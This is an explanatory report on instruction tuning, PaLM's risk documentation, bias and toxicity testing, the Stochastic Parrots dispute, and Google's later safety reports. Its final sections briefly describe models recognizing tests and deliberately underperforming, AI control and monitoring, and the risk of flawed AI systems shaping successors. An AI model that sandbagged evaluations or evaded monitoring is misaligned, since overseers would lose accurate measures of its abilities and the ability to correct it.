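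A few months later, Meta and several universities challenged the idea that a model needs so much instruction data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. People judged its responses at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58 percent of the time, and as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time. It also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it how to style its answers.

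This is partly a disagreement about what to measure. *LIMIT* (2023) reports that models trained on the LIMA examples did better than others when GPT-4 judged their answers, but worse on tests like MMLU. Models trained on about 1,000 random examples from a more test-like dataset matched those trained on all 56,200 on these tests, but GPT-4 rated their answers poorly. Models trained on 1,000 examples of each kind did well both on the tests and in GPT-4's ratings.

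So a strong model may need few examples of any one kind, but it needs the right kinds. This fits Google's results, which are more about the number of different tasks than the number of examples. In LIMA's experiments, too, varied prompts helped, but more examples of the same sort didn't necessarily help. But a thousand examples can't cover everything. Only 13 of LIMA's were about refusing harmful requests, and the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

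### What recent recipes keep

Current developers usually treat instruction tuning as an early step. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published all the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages after pretraining: instruction tuning, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program can often check. *WildTrace* (October 2026) still used the same order in its experiments on Olmo 3.

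The later stages now account for much of the improvement in reasoning. On competition math problems from 2025, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that answers without long reasoning scored 8 percent after instruction tuning, 23 percent after training on pairs and 58 percent after reinforcement learning. Its MMLU score rose only from 79 to 81 percent.

Flan's data is still used, but it makes up only about 90,000 of the 2.1 million instruction examples, according to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Ettinger and colleagues also included it in a late stage of pretraining, where it was 5 percent of the text, because they found that it improved question answering. Developers have also continued to choose their mixtures deliberately. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe, found the best data for each skill separately, then combined the sets and cut down the largest ones.

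One drawback of reusing Flan is that Google built it from datasets that other researchers use as tests. Ettinger and colleagues had to filter entire test or validation sets out of their late-stage data, and Flan was among the main sources. The tests from 2022 are also dated. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that a model can solve some BBH tasks by a shortcut, such as answering "triangle" whenever a description of a shape contains three line commands. The version of Olmo trained to reason at length gets 86.4 percent on MMLU, 11 points more than Flan-U-PaLM, with about a seventeenth of the parameters.

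## How did the papers treat risk, and how did critics respond?

Google studied PaLM's risks, but outsiders could not check the results because they could not use the model. In the announcement, Narang and Chowdhery wrote that it is crucial to analyze and document the risks of models trained on web text. They said the paper includes a datasheet, a model card, results on "Responsible AI" benchmarks, and analyses of the training data and the model's outputs for bias and other risks.

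A datasheet records where a dataset came from, what is in it, how its creators collected and filtered it, and which uses they advise against. A model card gives similar information about a finished model, including its intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. Both should help someone who did not build a system judge whether it suits their purpose.

### How researchers test for bias, toxicity and memorization

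A common test of bias relies on pronouns. In "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair", "she" must refer to the mechanic. If a model gets 95 percent of such sentences right when the mechanic is a man but only 80 percent when she is a woman, the 15-point gap shows how often a stereotype leads the model to misread the sentence. Researchers also have models complete an opening like "The Muslim woman was known for" hundreds of times, do the same for other groups, and compare the words that turn up. This can reveal associations that the researchers didn't think to look for, but people still have to decide which ones are harmful. Both methods cover only the groups and languages that the testers include.

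To measure toxicity, researchers have the model write many continuations of an opening text. A separate program, called a classifier, then estimates how likely readers are to find each continuation rude or hateful. The result depends heavily on how the researchers combine these estimates. Suppose 2 percent of a model's continuations are toxic, whatever the opening. If the researchers generate 25 continuations per opening and count the openings that produce at least one toxic continuation, they get 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40 percent. Both figures are correct for the same model, so toxicity scores from different papers are hard to compare. Classifiers may also flag a harmless sentence because it mentions a minority, or miss an insult in polite language.

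Memorization is the word-for-word reproduction of training text. To measure it, researchers give the model the first part of passages from its training data and count how often it continues with exactly the original words. Reciting a software license that appears on thousands of web pages does no harm, but completing somebody's home address might. A low average rate can still include such cases, because even 0.1 percent of a 780-billion-token training set is 780 million tokens. Exact matching also misses copies in which a single word has changed.

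Biderman was pleased that Google had measured memorization in PaLM. In *Thoughts on Google's PaLM, a 540B parameter language model*, she noted that the results closely matched an equation from earlier research by Carlini and colleagues, although such curves usually depend heavily on the model. She joked that PaLM might really be a big EleutherAI model, but said it was far too early to draw conclusions. If the equation held for models with different training data, developers could estimate before training a larger model how much it would memorize.

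Narang and Chowdhery cautioned that Google's analysis outlines only some of PaLM's potential risks, and that judging the actual harms requires a separate analysis of each domain and task. In the medical study of Flan-PaLM, for example, clinicians identified potentially harmful answers that a general toxicity test would be unlikely to find, because an answer can omit a warning about a drug and still be polite. The study also suggests that PaLM's results on toxicity tests may not hold for Flan-PaLM, since even brief further training can change a model's answers a lot.

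The caveat is correct, but it leaves the most important work to whoever uses the model, and in 2022 only Google could decide who did that work on PaLM.

### Can anyone document 780 billion tokens?

Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, argued that nobody can adequately document as much text as PaLM was trained on. She cited personal information in over 30 percent of a sample covering 1 percent of PaLM's data, and 5.5 times as many "he/him" pronouns as "she/her".

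Biderman called Bender's Twitter thread on PaLM "spot on" and warned readers about a mistake in arithmetic. Names in books are less of a worry than names on web pages because they often belong to authors or fictional characters, but books account for very little of the problem. If 30 percent of all documents contain names and 11 percent of those documents are books, then 26.7 percent of all documents contain names and are not books.

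Bender could cite such figures only because Google had looked for them and published them, which counts in favor of the datasheet. Whether the datasheet was adequate depends on what the reader needs from it. Developers can learn from it that men's pronouns are far more common than women's, so they know to test for gender bias. But someone who wants to know whether their own medical history is in the data would need to be able to search the text, because percentages can't answer that question.

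Other critics objected that they could not examine the model. Slator's trade press report *Google Pathways Language Model* quotes tweets by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, and the neuroscientist Nathan Whitmore. Marcus called PaLM "actually a step back" and complained of cherry-picked examples, "anecdotal data only" and no access for scientists. Whitmore asked what the point was of developing such models if people could not widely use or study them. Marcus was wrong about the data, since Google had reported scores on dozens of standard tests. His complaint about access was fair, because outsiders could not check Google's measurements of bias or look for problems that Google had missed.

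A good argument for not publishing a powerful model is that once its parameters are public, the developer can't take them back, and anyone can train away its safeguards. A company can instead let selected researchers test the model on the company's machines, which allows some outside checking without that danger. But this may not be enough for research on how models learn. Biderman wanted PaLM's checkpoints, copies of the model saved at various points during training. She wrote that one feature of the project would be a "god-send" if people had access to the checkpoints, and she expected the interesting papers on the subject to come from Google.

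### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

Bender had already made her argument about documentation in a 2020 paper whose co-authors included Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. The paper led to a public dispute between Gebru and Dean.

Its title, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", compares language models to parrots that repeat what they have heard, with an element of chance. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* describes four worries in the draft. Training large models takes a lot of energy and money, which favors rich organizations, while climate change harms marginalized people most. Developers collect so much text that they can't check it for abuse and prejudice. Work on ever larger models takes effort away from models that might actually understand language or learn from smaller,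 carefully chosen datasets. And because the models write fluently, people can easily use them to deceive others.

The draft's discussion of energy relied on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that training one version of BERT, a Google language model, produced 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly as much as a round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco. They estimated 626,155 pounds for one method that automatically searches for a good network design.

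Dean explained the company's objections in a December 2020 email to staff, which Platformer reproduced in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, along with an earlier email from Gebru to colleagues. Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research. He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work showing "much greater efficiencies", and raised concerns about bias without considering recent ways to reduce it. He also objected that reviewers had received the paper one day before the conference deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it was submitted before they could respond. He took responsibility for the decision, which he said he and a colleague had made.

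Gebru described the process differently. She wrote that she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment, and had waited two months without feedback from the policy staff. Then her manager's manager told her to retract it within about a week. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she was not supposed to know who had written them. Both accounts of the timing could be true, because informally telling one department about a paper is different from submitting a finished paper for review.

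Dean's scientific objections look weaker as grounds for withdrawing the paper. MIT Technology Review found that the draft, which had 128 references, mentioned research on making models cheaper to run and on measuring bias, but argued that these efforts were not enough. This only partly answers Dean, because measuring bias is different from reducing it. But authors can usually fix a gap in a literature review by adding a few references and a paragraph, and Bender said she was "very open" to suggestions. The conference's reviewers could also have asked for changes. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru and members of her former team also disputed Dean's judgment of the paper, Fortune (2020) reported.

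Dean and Gebru also disagreed about how she left Google. Dean wrote that she had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he and his colleague had consulted, and had said she would otherwise leave and work on an end date. He said he accepted her resignation. Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her vacation, and that Google cut off her email before she got back. She said publicly that the company had forced her out, and VentureBeat reports that she said she never offered to resign. Both sides agree that she raised the possibility of leaving, but asking to discuss a date after a vacation doesn't clearly amount to resigning. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

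Google later dismissed Margaret Mitchell, another member of the ethics team who had worked on the paper. Gebru had led the research proposing datasheets for datasets, and Mitchell the research proposing model cards. Both researchers had left after the dispute by the time Google used these methods to document PaLM in 2022.

### What PaLM took from the critics

Google's researchers knew the stochastic parrots paper well. Tech Brew noted in its report on PaLM's release that they cite it. The citation doesn't show that they agreed with the criticism, but some people worked on both projects. Bender (2022), in slides from September titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, lists seven people who worked on the paper. Three of them, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, are also among the PaLM team members whom Narang and Chowdhery thank. Their contributions to PaLM are not listed,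 but all three seem more likely to have improved its analysis of risk than to have argued for a larger model.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) recommends curating and documenting datasets "rather than ingesting everything on the web", weighing environmental and financial costs first, and looking for research directions other than ever larger models. Google partly followed the advice on documentation but plainly rejected the last recommendation, since PaLM's main purpose was to find out what a larger model could do.

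The environmental argument is harder to settle. Dean was right that efficiency matters, but PaLM was a dense model and probably too large for its training budget. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee lower emissions, because a company can use the savings to train more models. In July 2024, Google disclosed that emissions from its data centers had risen 13 percent in 2023, citing the "AI transition". Goldman (2024), in *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*, reports that Dean thought AI did not cause most of the increase and that the field needed "algorithmic breakthroughs".

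Alex Hanna, a former Google ethics researcher, told Tech Brew (2023) that the paper was "pretty prescient" about problems that researchers were still working on. Her assessment is fair on documentation and deceptive text. The paper's doubts about the value of larger models have held up less well, given how much models have improved since.

### What Dean has said about risk

In his January 2023 post *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, Dean warned that language models can produce misinformation or toxic text and that image generators can depict events that never happened. He wrote that Google must make sure new systems are safe before releasing them broadly.

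But much of this section is company language. Around the same time, Dean, Pichai, Hassabis and two other Google executives signed the company's statement *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*. The statement has nearly the same list of principles as the section, and both contain the sentence "More than words on paper, we apply our AI Principles in practice".

The joint statement is more specific than Dean's post. Its list of risks includes releasing AI too early or with too little testing, amplifying social biases, weakening cybersecurity and increasing inequality, including in the labor market. It also lists AI that seems to have abilities it lacks, for instance when people attribute human traits to a chatbot, which is close to a concern in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. The executives mention a "differentiated and careful approach" to access for new systems, including PaLM. This is the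 closest they come to answering Marcus and Whitmore, and they do not explain which harms they expected from giving researchers access.

Dean spoke more freely in the February 2025 interview with Patel. He named misinformation and automated hacking as possible misuses, and said his view fell between those of people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He wants society to steer AI with policy and technical safeguards, and considers safety "an engineering problem". His example was aircraft software, where mistakes can kill people but engineers have learned to work rigorously.

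Patel objected that aircraft don't design their own successors. If AI systems help build better AI systems, a hidden flaw in one could carry over to much more capable ones, and people might not be able to correct it in time. Noam Shazeer, also interviewed, replied that judging text seems easier than writing it, so models could check one another. Patel pointed out that AI would eventually write much of the code for those checks too. He asked what Dean would want to be sure of before letting Gemini 4 help with AI research.

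Dean answered, without naming a particular test, that a model could explore ideas and run experiments while people decided which changes to adopt, and that developers should understand a system's abilities before deploying it. Human approval is a sensible safeguard as long as people can understand the changes they approve. It gets weaker if a model proposes thousands of changes, or if reviewers have to rely on other models to explain them. Dean conceded that the problem was not easy, but thought it was possible to make such systems safe.

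He also argued that a company keeps some control when people use a model through its website or programming interface, because it can see what they do and set limits. Google would have lost that control if it had published PaLM's parameters.

### What Google tests for now

By 2026, Google was also testing for much more severe harms. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These risks require a different method from the toxicity tests of 2022, which measured what a model tended to write. Testers have to establish what a determined person could get the model to do, so they try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation.

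They also have to estimate how much that performance would help someone in the real world. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google looked for plausible scenarios in which the model could help someone cause severe harm with such weapons. Its researchers used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgment. They called their estimates of the harm "highly uncertain" because there is little past data.

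The Argon report also covers the possibility that a model might recognize a test (evaluation awareness) and deliberately underperform. Researchers who measure bias or toxicity normally assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The report also discusses AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model in case it acts against its developers' wishes. This is closer to Patel's worry than to anything on the executives' list from early 2023.

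Google has not always documented its later models as it did PaLM. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to disclose its models' abilities, limitations and appropriate uses. But Fortune (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no model card on April 9, 2025, a week after a spokesperson had said that one was "forthcoming". The public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro by then, whereas Google had described PaLM's risks before the public could use it.

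Critics still want more outside scrutiny. The Argon report has sections on independent external testing, and in April Google had updated the rules behind such assessments, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises its stricter security standard but describes the new governance section as thin. It concludes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with "limited external accountability".
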